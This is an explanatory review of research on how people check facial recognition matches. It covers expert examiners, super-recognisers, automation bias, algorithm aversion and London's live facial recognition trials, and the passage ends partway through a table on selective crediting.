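Facial examiners are specialists who compare faces in detail, often for police investigations or the courts. Super-recognisers are people with exceptional natural ability at recognising faces, and some police forces now recruit them. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared both groups with novices, laboratory teams and algorithms on a proficiency test from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. The test had 20 difficult pairs of faces, modelled on high-quality casework.

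| Who took the test | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 106 | 76.2% |
| Open-source algorithms | 10 | 87.6% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Facial examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratory teams | 19 | 97.4% |

These scores measure how often a person rates a true pair higher than a false one, not the percentage of answers that were correct. Guessing would score 50%. The differences between examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms were not statistically significant, but all three groups scored clearly higher than the novices, and the laboratory teams scored highest.

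Examiners and super-recognisers made different kinds of mistake. Some super-recognisers were highly confident that two different people were the same person, a mistake the examiners never made. The examiners also answered "inconclusive" almost 10% of the time, while super-recognisers hardly ever did. In a criminal investigation, an examiner's caution may matter more than the similar scores suggest. But only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people, so each examiner had few chances to declare a false match.

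Examiners need time to be accurate, so an agency that rushes good examiners could lose most of the benefit of hiring them. Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for super-recognisers. In an earlier experiment that Towler and colleagues used for comparison, examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds.

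Other studies have also found that specialists do better. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test on which students had error rates above 30% and professional groups below 10%. That study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Man Versus Machine*, ranks fingerprint examiners below facial examiners, so experience in another forensic field is not a substitute for experience with faces. Noyes's *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (2025) found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people when one face in each pair was masked.

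The source of examiners' skill is less clear. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) attributes it to rigorous training and professional experience rather than innate ability alone. The passport officers also had training and experience, but these did not help them. Examiners receive more of both, but they may also have started with more talent or learned from colleagues who corrected their mistakes. White and colleagues could not separate these causes in their 2015 study.

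### Selecting people and combining their judgements

If ability varies so much and experience does little to improve it, an agency might test its staff and choose the best. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, tried this with 114 students. The students took a set of standard face tests and, a week later, reviewed candidate lists of four faces from the Australian passport software. Those who had scored at least one standard deviation above average on the tests got 77.9% of the lists right, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. Their false alarm rate was 13.1%, compared with 20.8%. The gain was modest, and many of the selected students did worse than average on the lists.

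In the newest study, *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) examined 270 Berlin Police officers who had completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from authentic police material. The 68 officers who counted as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests did better as a group on all five police tests, by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the laboratory tests were not sensitive enough to pick out individuals reliably. A force that wants good reviewers would do better to test them on the kind of images they will handle.

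Balsdon and colleagues got a larger improvement by averaging the ratings of several people who worked separately. On the same type of score as in the proficiency test, individual students averaged 87.3%, while the combined ratings of three students averaged 94.1%. The combined ratings of three selected students reached 96.3%. Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, and someone who says "match" too readily can offset someone who says it too rarely. The benefit levelled off at about eight people.

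Averaging ratings can also reduce accuracy. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed ratings from 73 people, ranging from students to professional examiners, and combined them in pairs. The closer two people were in ability, the more the pair outperformed its better member working alone. The same held when one partner was an algorithm, which scored 94.7% alone. Averaging its ratings with a person's improved on that score if the person was no more than about 9 points behind. With most people who were further behind, the combination did worse than the algorithm alone.

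Agencies that use a second reviewer may instead require both to agree. If two of Edakoth's volunteers judged independently, both would accept only about 4% of the false pairs in the strictest band (0.21 × 0.21), but they would also both accept only 45% of the true pairs (0.67 × 0.67). The real figure for false pairs would be higher than 4%, because a lookalike that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the next.

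### How much a human check can promise

An agency with untrained officers and one with a forensic laboratory can both truthfully say that a human checks every match. In the proficiency test, 65 of the 106 novices were Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. The novices as a group rated a false pair above a true one about 24% of the time, while the laboratories did so less than 3% of the time. Agencies should therefore treat a police officer's judgement of a match as a novice's unless the officer has shown otherwise on a test. The passport officers' results show that a certificate from a short course is not enough.

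Using examiners for every check would be expensive but perhaps possible. Examiners reported spending about 26 minutes on each pair in the proficiency test. The UK's national database is searched about 25,000 times a month. At that pace, examining one candidate from each search would take nearly 11,000 hours a month, or the work of roughly 70 full-time examiners, and examining ten would take roughly 700 examiners. Routine work may go faster than a test, but an agency that wants expert review still has a strong reason to keep its candidate lists short.

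Reviewers may detect wrong matches less well at work than in tests if wrong matches are rarer there. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, three-quarters of the pairs were false, so the volunteers were often reminded that lookalikes exist. White and colleagues (2015) cite a laboratory experiment in which people checking photo identity cards missed more of the false ones when only 10% were false. The same could happen in an agency with a strict threshold and a gallery that usually contains the wanted person. Its reviewers would see mostly correct matches, and the rare wrong match would look very similar to the wanted person.

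## Over-trust in the system's answer

Reviewers who see the software's answer before they decide may give it more weight than it deserves, a tendency known as over-trust or automation bias.

Reviewers over-trust a system when they disregard its known error rate or evidence in plain view, such as an identity card in someone else's name. Following a system that is usually right is not over-trust in itself.

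### How much weight an answer deserves

Suppose a system answers "same person" for 95% of true pairs and 5% of false ones. That answer is then 19 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one. The reviewer, however, thinks the faces belong to different people, a judgement they reach for 30% of true pairs and 80% of false ones. If the system and the reviewer err independently, the odds that this is a true pair are:

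odds = (true pairs ÷ false pairs) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.30 ÷ 0.80)

If true and false pairs are equally common, the odds that a pair is true are about 7 to 1, a probability of 88%, and the reviewer should follow the system. If only one pair in 20 is true, the probability falls to 27%, and the reviewer should keep to their own judgement. Even with the same software and reviewer, a habit of deferring can therefore be sensible in an agency whose searches usually find the right person but over-trust in one whose searches usually don't.

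If people in the experiments move towards the software's answer, the software has influenced them, but they may have been right to follow it.

### Experiments with right and wrong labels

The early experiments used invented systems. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled theirs on airport passport gates, where an operator watches a screen and can overrule the machine. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed two different people. A label beside each pair read "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow.

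In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The researchers warned both groups that some labels were wrong. They told the first group to ignore the labels and the second to check each pair carefully before deciding. The table gives the share of pairs that the students judged correctly.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Correct label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
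|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even the students who tried to ignore the labels did better when the labels were correct than when they were wrong. Those who checked each pair missed more than half of the impostors labelled "same".

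Some of this influence was reasonable, because advice as good as one's own judgement deserves some weight. Three in four of the labels that gave an answer were correct, and students in the first experiment were right on about 75% of the unresolved pairs. The students also rejected many correct labels, so they were not following the advice blindly.

In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann gave the students more reason to trust the labels. During the first third of the task, the screen showed whether each answer had been correct, and wrong labels appeared only in the final third. In that final third, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones on true pairs, and 39 points lower on false pairs.

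A long run of correct answers may therefore make a rare wrong one harder to catch, which would be a problem for any accurate system. But each student saw only one false pair with a wrong label in that final part, so the 39-point gap depends on 30 judgements. Accuracy with wrong labels was significantly worse than in the first experiment, but not significantly worse than in the second.

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the students may have attended to the labels instead of the faces. If so, people should be worse at telling faces apart when they see labels. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 volunteers in Maryland. They analysed the answers of 343, excluding those who made mistakes on photographs of celebrities.

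The volunteers judged 12 pairs on paper. One group saw no labels, another saw labels said to come from a computer, and a third saw labels said to come from a person. In each labelled group, half of the volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels contained no information.

Volunteers accepted 25% of the false pairs labelled "same person", 17% of those labelled "different people", and 19% of those without labels. They could tell the faces apart about as well with either label (d′ was 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different", a difference within the margin of error), but "same" labels made them readier to accept a match (their criterion was 0.05, compared with 0.27 for "different" labels).

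The supposed source of the labels made almost no difference. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when the label was attributed to a computer and by 8.3 when it was attributed to a person. Yet 18% of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8% who did not trust a computer. The term "automation bias" may therefore be too narrow for this effect. A second officer who knows a colleague's conclusion could be swayed in much the same way as one who sees the software's.

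### Hidden faces and stated accuracy

Labels have more influence when the faces are harder to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan and colleagues gave a similar test to 150 people. For one group, they covered the lower part of one face in each pair with a digital mask. They then tested another 497 people, telling some that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others 95%, though the labels were random throughout. The criterion shift in the table is the difference between people's criterion with "different" labels and with "same" labels.

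| Faces and stated accuracy | False pairs accepted, label "different" | False pairs accepted, label "same" | Criterion shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, accuracy not stated | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Mask, accuracy not stated | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Mask, "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Mask, "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

Masks more than doubled the influence of the labels. People made more mistakes with masked faces but reported the same average confidence, so they seem not to have noticed how much they relied on the algorithm. Blurred CCTV stills might have a similar effect, but the study did not test them.

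Barragan and colleagues conclude that telling people about an algorithm's errors reduces its influence, because the criterion shift was smaller in both groups that knew a figure. But most of that reduction came from pairs labelled "different". People who knew a figure accepted 21–24% of the false pairs with that label, compared with 13% of people who did not. For false pairs labelled "same", the rates were closer, at 29–32% and 33%. Police reviewers mostly look at people the software has put forward as possible matches, so the results for pairs labelled "same" are the most relevant to them. On these figures, a warning about accuracy would have done little to stop them accepting a wrong candidate. The comparison is tentative because it is between different samples of people.

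### When the system is almost always right

Labels that are wrong 20% or 50% of the time do not represent current software well. Two newer studies based the system's answers on the output of real neural networks, and their findings partly differ from the earlier ones.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) also made impostors rare, as they are at a border. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people. The system judged all 160 correctly, and the researchers told participants that its accuracy on earlier tests had been over 99.9%. Participants rated each pair on their own and then again after seeing the system's answer. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

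Answers with and without scores improved people's sensitivity by about the same amount. But the group without scores was more willing to say "match" and missed more impostors. This tendency emerged within the first 40 pairs and appeared even in the ratings people gave before they saw the system's answer.

People who saw scores also adjusted their reliance sensibly, changing their ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and little when it was close. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" changed their ratings by similar amounts for all pairs, which left them overconfident about the pairs that were hardest for the system to classify.

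In the study by Mueller and colleagues, another 111 people judged the same pairs without hearing of any system. They leaned towards "match" about as much as the group that saw bare answers, and more than the group that saw scores. People probably lean towards "match" whenever impostors are rare, whether or not a computer is involved. The scores reduced that tendency, but there is little sign that the bare answers increased it, although Mueller and colleagues attribute the missed impostors to them. The system never made a mistake, so the study did not measure how often people would have caught one.

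*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested people using a system that made mistakes. The 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Once the faces had disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the participants knew this figure. The researchers created its six errors by reversing the network's answer on pairs whose scores were close to the threshold.

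The system's help raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Participants relied on it more when they had less time, changing their answer on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs. The benefit was also largest at two seconds. The same pattern appeared in an earlier version of the experiment with an easier test, but it was not statistically significant.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate. Their accuracy dropped by 44% of its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five seconds and 31% at ten. The difference between speeds was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each speed. The study shows that time pressure increases reliance on the system, but it doesn't settle whether time pressure also makes people accept more wrong answers.

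These conditions are hard to compare with real work. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds for processing a traveller at passport control, much longer than any of the times they tested. But according to Fysh and Bindemann, a single operator may have to watch up to seven automated gates at once.

Together, the two newer studies confirm that people move towards the system's answer and that a wrong answer leads some of them to abandon a correct judgement. They also show that a good system improves people's accuracy overall. The older experiments could hardly have shown this because their labels were unreliable.

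### Scores and places on a candidate list

Reviewers working through a candidate list may also be influenced by the candidates' scores or by their order.

Stewart and Kukucka of Towson University tested the effect of confidence scores in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). They showed 149 people recruited online a surveillance image of a suspect in a real case, with three candidates that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The candidates were lookalikes from the internet, presumably innocent, and the researchers randomly assigned them "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

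| Score assigned | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the suspect when it had a higher score. But the 110 people who picked a candidate divided almost evenly among the three, so the scores had no clear effect on whom they chose. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the top candidate's share runs from about 26% to 43%.

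Even the effect on ratings may not be entirely due to the scores. The first candidate always had the 98 and the last always had the 84, so position on the list could account for some of the effect. Many participants were also inattentive, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on six questions about what they had seen.

Stewart and Kukucka compare their results with a 2012 study of fingerprint examiners by Dror and colleagues. Police fingerprint systems also rank candidates by similarity, and Dror's team shuffled the ranking before giving the lists to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. The apparent ranking changed these professionals' decisions as well as their impressions.

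Experience may explain the contrast. Fingerprint examiners may have learned over many cases that the top candidate is often right, and so kept looking there after the researchers shuffled the candidates. The Towson participants completed only two searches and had no time to form such a habit. Nobody appears to have repeated the shuffling experiment with police facial recognition reviewers, the obvious group to test.

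Participants in the Towson study may have over-trusted the system in another way. About three-quarters named one of three innocent people, although they could have answered "none of them". They may have assumed that a search that returns candidates must have found the suspect. A random score could influence how they compared the candidates without affecting that assumption. The study had no group that saw the same faces without being told about the software, so some or all of these choices may have been ordinary mistakes about strangers' faces.

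Scores helped participants in Mueller's study, where the scores were real and participants knew the threshold, but misled those in Stewart and Kukucka's, where the scores were random and participants knew only that higher meant more similar. A reviewer who sees "93%" on a screen with no explanation of the scale is closer to the second situation.

### How London officers responded to live alerts

Experiments cannot show how officers behave when a real person is walking away from them. The best-known field evidence comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in ten deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). Each of their counts is one lower than in the later comparison of London with South Wales.

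| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts eligible for analysis | 42 |
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person | 26 |
| Person lost in the crowd | 4 |
| Identity check showed the wrong person | 14 |
| Identity check showed the right person | 8 |

The officers rejected 38% of the system's 42 alerts, so they did not simply obey it. Their judgement also improved the results, since 36% of the 22 completed stops involved the right person, while 19% of all alerts were confirmed as correct.

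The officers still let many errors through. If all 16 alerts they rejected were wrong, which nobody checked, they faced at least 30 false alerts and acted on at least 14, nearly half. The volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested accepted 21% of their most difficult false pairs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the officers had street images and little time. They were also deciding whether to question someone, which reasonably requires less certainty than declaring that two photographs show the same person.

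Fussey and Murray list a "presumption to intervene", along with inconsistency, among the problems with how officers assessed alerts. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* explains the phrase as a tendency to act on the system's results and engage the people it flagged, even when they were not the people on the watchlist. Only about one in five alerts was confirmed as correct, so this presumption gave the alerts more weight than they deserved. The officers could not have known that exact figure at the time, although wrong stops were adding up during the trials.

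The same article describes later work on why officers might respond this way. Officers normally become suspicious because of something they have observed themselves. With live facial recognition, a computer makes the first suggestion and the officer interprets it, so the officer approaches the person already primed to see a suspect. In evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens warned that if officers deferred too much to the system, a human decision could become an automated one in practice. They wanted police to monitor how often officers decide against the system's advice.

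A later stop in London fits the definition of over-trust more clearly than the trial figures do. According to Computer Weekly, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, after the system wrongly matched him to someone on a watchlist. He showed them several identity documents, but they held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. An alert can justify questioning someone, but these officers continued to act on the match after seeing evidence against it. A single case does not show how common such over-trust is.

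The Metropolitan Police rejected the 2019 review. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) quotes Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball as saying that the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone". He said the deployments had identified wanted offenders and that the public would expect the police to try new methods. The force preferred its own error rate of 0.1% of everyone scanned, but that figure does not measure what officers do after an alert.

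Accounts of the review's independence also differ. The same news report described it as commissioned by the police, whereas Fussey and Murray state that it was externally funded through a research project. The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) calls it the first independently funded academic report on a UK force's use of the technology. The researchers had sent the Met a draft and offered it a right of reply, which it declined.

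Forty-two alerts are a small sample. The software and police procedures may have changed since, and the scale of scanning certainly has. In October 2025, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) said that more than 3 million people had been scanned in London over the previous year.

### Whether it is rational to defer

If the algorithm is better than the reviewer, the reviewer might do best to always accept its answer. The results of Hua and colleagues strongly support this objection. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one only 138 times. If they had always deferred, they would have scored 92.3% instead of 78.9%. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, always deferring would have produced a perfect score, which no participant achieved.

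Feeling certain was not a reliable guide either. Hua's participants were right 73.9% of the time when they were "definitely" sure of their first answer. The published counts imply that when they were that sure and disagreed with the system, the system was right in at least 80% of cases. Many of their remaining errors came from overruling the system when it was correct, which is the opposite of over-trust.

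Deferring to the system makes a reviewer more accurate if the system is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. This is usually true when the system has a much lower error rate than the reviewer, provided it was tested on similar images and a similar mix of true and false pairs. It is probably true when the reviewer is untrained and is comparing two clear photographs.

A reviewer who always defers to the system cannot catch its errors. In Hua's test, such a reviewer would have approved all six of the system's mistakes along with its 72 correct answers, the same result as having no reviewer. An agency might reasonably accept that error rate, but it could not then call the reviewer a safeguard.

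When an algorithm compares faces better than a reviewer does, the reviewer can improve on its answer only by using information the algorithm lacks, such as an identity document or a record showing that the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. A reviewer could sensibly refuse to accept a match on these grounds while still deferring to the software on likeness. This is different from overruling the software because the two faces look slightly different.

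The objection is weakest for police searches that use no threshold. At a passport gate, the system answers "same" or "different", and tests can measure how often it is right. A search without a threshold ranks candidates and always returns someone, without classifying the top candidate as a match. A reviewer who accepts that candidate because they trust the algorithm's accuracy is therefore mistaking a ranking for a match decision.

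## Ignoring or overruling the system's answer

Reviewers can also give the software's answer too little weight, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that people who see themselves as experts may resist an algorithm's advice because they are overconfident in their ability.

Officers who disregard the system's answer aren't always averse to it. Some don't run a search or don't open the results, but this is aversion only if the search was worth running. Others dismiss the answer because the faces look different to them, which is aversion if the system is much better than they are at comparing faces. An officer may also overrule the answer for a good reason, such as a solid alibi, which isn't aversion. An agency that counts only leads and arrests can't tell these cases apart,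 because none of them adds to either count.

### People who overruled a nearly perfect system

Laboratory studies mostly test people who can see the system's answer and are free to dismiss it. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five such experiments with 608 adults recruited online in the UK. Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 of equal difficulty. For the second set, 378 participants saw a simulated system's answer with each pair, while the 230 in the control groups saw a message that the system was offline.

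The answers came from a real neural network that had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some answers to create errors, as Hua and colleagues later did. In the first four experiments, they chose pairs with scores close to the threshold. They instructed participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong, and in every experiment but one they also told them its exact accuracy.

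| What the aided group saw | People | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53 | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 48 | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate system, accuracy stated | 45 | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Weak system, accuracy stated | 46 | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Accurate system, accuracy not stated | 52 | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
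| Weak system, accuracy not stated | 49 | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| System wrong on easy pairs | 38 | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| System wrong on hard pairs | 47 | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The six groups with an accurate system improved by about 7 to 10 percentage points, while the control groups barely changed. But none of the six matched the system's accuracy. In the first experiment, the average participant got about 14 of the 84 aided pairs wrong and the system got two wrong, so at least about 12 of the participant's mistakes came from overruling correct answers.

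People had little reason to overrule the system so often. If a system is right 97.6% of the time, a person is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the system will be right in about 93% of their disagreements. Adding a similarity score or stating the system's accuracy did not significantly change how much people gained.

Participants also missed errors that the system made. In the last experiment, one group's system was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. The group did worse than the system alone, although Carragher and Hancock had predicted that it would do better by correcting the system's obvious mistakes. The system's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy even on these easy pairs.

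These results show that people gave the system too little weight overall, but not that they disliked taking advice from a computer. No group received the same advice from a person, so participants might have overruled a human expert just as often. In tests by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, volunteers were more likely to distrust another person than a computer. Being told to correct the system may also have made some participants feel they should sometimes disagree with it.

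Kokje and colleagues tested whether a system's stated accuracy affects how much it helps people, using an openly available algorithm that made its own errors. They told 94 students that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown, although it was right on about 93% of pairs in every condition. The system's help significantly improved students' performance when they were told its accuracy was 95% or unknown, but not when they were told it was 70%. The three conditions did not differ significantly from one another, though, so any effect of the low stated accuracy was probably small.

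### Trust and the system's two mistakes

Carragher, Hancock and Daniel Sturman later studied whether people who trust the system use it better. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 US adults judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system they knew was 95% accurate. Their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%.

The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system had a median accuracy gain of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But of the two pairs the system got wrong, the trusting group judged an average of 1.06 correctly, compared with 1.33 for the distrustful group. On a 40-pair test, that difference lowers accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, much less than the trusting group's extra gain. An agency that encouraged trust might therefore make its staff more accurate overall but less likely to catch the software's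 mistakes.

Participants predicted that they would score 81.5% on average with the system's help, although they could have scored 95% by accepting all its answers. Only 12 of the 160 expected to improve on the system, but 37 did, including 15 who got every pair right. Another 37 scored exactly 95%. Eight of these had accepted every answer, and another eight had corrected both of the system's errors but overruled two of its correct answers.

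The people who equalled or beat the system had been better than the rest at matching faces on their own, and those who trusted the system more also tended to score higher. These results suggest that agencies could select staff who work well with software, though someone who beats a system may not work well with it. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 30 of the 94 students outscored the algorithm on the pairs they judged without its help.

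How confident people felt about matching faces was not significantly related to how well they did, with or without the system. An agency that lets its most confident reviewers overrule the software may therefore not be choosing its most accurate ones.

### Evidence from forecasting and the courts

The term algorithm aversion is usually traced to a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They found that people avoided an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

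The last of Carragher and Hancock's experiments is the closest test of this idea with faces. If noticing mistakes puts people off a system, the group whose system failed on easy pairs should have gained less than the group whose system failed on hard ones. Their gains were similar, at 7.6 and 6.6 percentage points. But obvious errors are easier to correct, which could have hidden some loss of trust. In the later study, trust rose slightly after people used the system, and 14 of the 30 who had distrusted it said afterwards that it had helped.

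Unlike forecasters, face reviewers may never learn whether an answer was right, so a reviewer who wrongly thinks the software has made a mistake could lose trust in it without being corrected. The participants in these experiments also received almost no feedback, yet most improved, so this loss of trust does not seem to happen quickly. Nobody appears to have tested whether it happens over years on the job.

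Evidence from courts is harder to apply to facial recognition, where there is only one right answer to whether two photographs show the same person. The experiments that Ho and colleagues cite suggest that some judges ignored risk scores, but a judge may have legal reasons to depart from a score, so ignoring it is not necessarily a mistake.

Some judges may have ignored the scores because they thought themselves better qualified, and police and border staff probably think the same of themselves. They would often be wrong, since the passport officers in Sydney were no better than students at comparing faces. The volunteers in the aid experiments overruled the system too often even though they had no professional reputation to defend. Professionals might overrule it even more often, or they might learn from daily use that it is usually right.

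### What a missed match costs

Operators at passport gates check travellers whom the machine has rejected. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of face pairs that show different people and to reject fewer than 5% of pairs that show the same person. If 10,000 travellers use a gate performing exactly at those limits, and ten of them carry someone else's passport, the gate will reject about 500 genuine travellers and almost certainly all ten impostors. An operator who assumes that every rejection is a mistake will be right about 98% of the time but will admit every impostor the gate rejected.

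The ten impostors are hypothetical, but *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, estimates that under 1% of passengers present a fake document. Its participants made more errors on whichever type of pair was rarer, those showing the same person or those showing different people. Kokje and colleagues found that rarity had no significant effect on accuracy when an algorithm helped, but their rarest condition included only two pairs of different people.

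With a live camera, an officer who dismisses a correct alert lets a wanted person walk away. The harm depends on why the police want that person, and could range from an unpaid fine to another violent crime. In a retrospective search, a reviewer who rejects the right candidate may close off the only lead in a case, though the police may still find the person by other means. The mistake may also leave an innocent suspect under suspicion for longer.

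### Why missed matches rarely come to light

Someone arrested after a wrong match knows the police have the wrong person, and can tell a lawyer, a court or a reporter. Robert Williams's arrest became public this way. When a reviewer rejects a correct match, the person it identified has no reason to complain, and the victim of the crime probably never learns the software found a suspect.

An agency may not know that a reviewer has passed over the right person. If its log records only "no match", the entry looks the same as when the person was missing from the gallery. The agency might discover the mistake if police later identify the person from fingerprints or a confession and somebody checks the old candidate list. Without such a check, an agency could take a lack of complaints as evidence that its reviewers are accurate, even though complaints would reveal only false matches.

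Field data have the same gap. In live facial recognition trials, officers dismissed 16 of 42 alerts in London and 188 of 268 in South Wales (excluding the football final), but nobody established who the dismissed people were, so any number of London's 16 could have been wanted. If those 16 alerts had been right as often as those that led to a completed identity check (36%), officers would have let about six wanted people go. The true number is probably lower, since officers presumably dismissed the least convincing matches.

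No police force or border agency appears to have published a count of dismissed alerts that turned out to be correct. Without such a count, nobody can tell whether officers in the field overrule these systems too often, as the volunteers did, or not often enough.

### Whether ignoring a weak system protects people

The experiments give some support to the view that ignoring the output is the safest response to a system that is often wrong. People with the 54.8% accurate system did about as well as they had alone, whereas accepting its every answer would have lowered their accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points. This was true even of the group who knew only that the system would be correct on "most" pairs.

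Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can judge roughly how accurate a system is as they use it. Participants may instead have followed it only on pairs where they would otherwise have guessed, which would have done little harm to their accuracy. In either case, they had to be free to disregard it. Even with that freedom, wrong labels can lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

For police, whether ignoring alerts reduces total harm depends on how often the alerts are right and how serious each kind of mistake is. If the London officers had ignored every alert, they would have spared 14 people a wrongful stop and failed to find 8 wanted people. That would have reduced total harm only if missing one wanted person was less serious than stopping 1.75 innocent people. That might be the case if the stops were long and hostile and the warrants were for minor offences, but probably not if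 the wanted people were violent.

A passport officer who ignores the system still has to compare the faces, and usually does so less accurately. In the experiment where participants knew the system was 92.9% accurate, the average participant made about 13 errors in 84 pairs with its help and about 20 without it. At a passport desk, the extra errors would mean letting more impostors through or turning more genuine travellers away.

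Police can decline to follow a lead, so ignoring the software may spare innocent lookalikes altogether. But detectives who feel they must name somebody may instead rely on a doubtful eyewitness or a hunch and suspect a different innocent person. In that case, ignoring the software reduces total harm only if the alternative is more reliable.

A force that considers its system too weak can raise the threshold or stop using the system, which changes the risk for everyone the force searches for. If individual officers quietly ignore the results, a person's protection depends on which officer gets the case.

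## Crediting only the output that confirms a suspicion

A detective who already suspects somebody may accept a face match to that person and dismiss a match to anyone else. This is called selective crediting, or selective adherence.

Selective crediting differs from over-trust, in which a user accepts a system's answer whatever it is. It also differs from contextual bias, in which irrelevant facts about a person change how alike two faces look, whether or not a computer has compared them. An arrest record could cause both selective crediting and contextual bias, by making the reviewer more willing to believe the software and by making the candidate look more like the probe. But if the reviewer had suspected the candidate from the start, hiding the record might remove only the contextual bias.

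### How much a suspicion should count

It is not a mistake to hold a belief before seeing the system's answer. An officer with good evidence against someone needs less from the software than an officer with none. The mistake lies in changing the weight of the answer according to whether it is welcome. In terms of odds:

odds after the search = odds before the search × Lʷ

*L* is how many times more likely the system is to give its answer if this is the right person than if it is not, and *w* is the weight the user gives that answer. A well-calibrated user has a *w* of 1. Over-trust means *w* is above 1, and algorithm aversion means it is below 1. In selective crediting, *w* is higher when the answer agrees with the user than when it disagrees.

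Suppose an officer is 75% sure of a suspect (odds of 3 to 1), and the system is right about 95% of true pairs and 95% of false ones. A "match" should raise the officer's confidence to about 98%, and a "no match" should lower it to about 14%. An officer who gives a "match" its full weight but a "no match" only a quarter (*w* = 0.25) would still be 59% sure after a "no match", and so would think the suspect was probably guilty after either result.

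The calculation assumes that the officer's evidence is independent of the face match. If the suspicion began when a colleague thought the man looked like the person on the CCTV footage, a match partly reflects the same resemblance. Even an officer who gave the system's output its proper weight would then count some of the evidence twice.

### A reviewer who looks cautious

Selective crediting can be hard to see in an agency's overall figures. In the hypothetical example below, a reviewer handles 400 cases, with 100 for each combination of prior belief and system answer. The system is right in 90 of each 100. The reviewer cannot tell which answers are wrong and decides using only the system's answer and the prior belief.

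| Reviewer's prior belief | System answers "match" | System answers "no match" |
|---|---|---|
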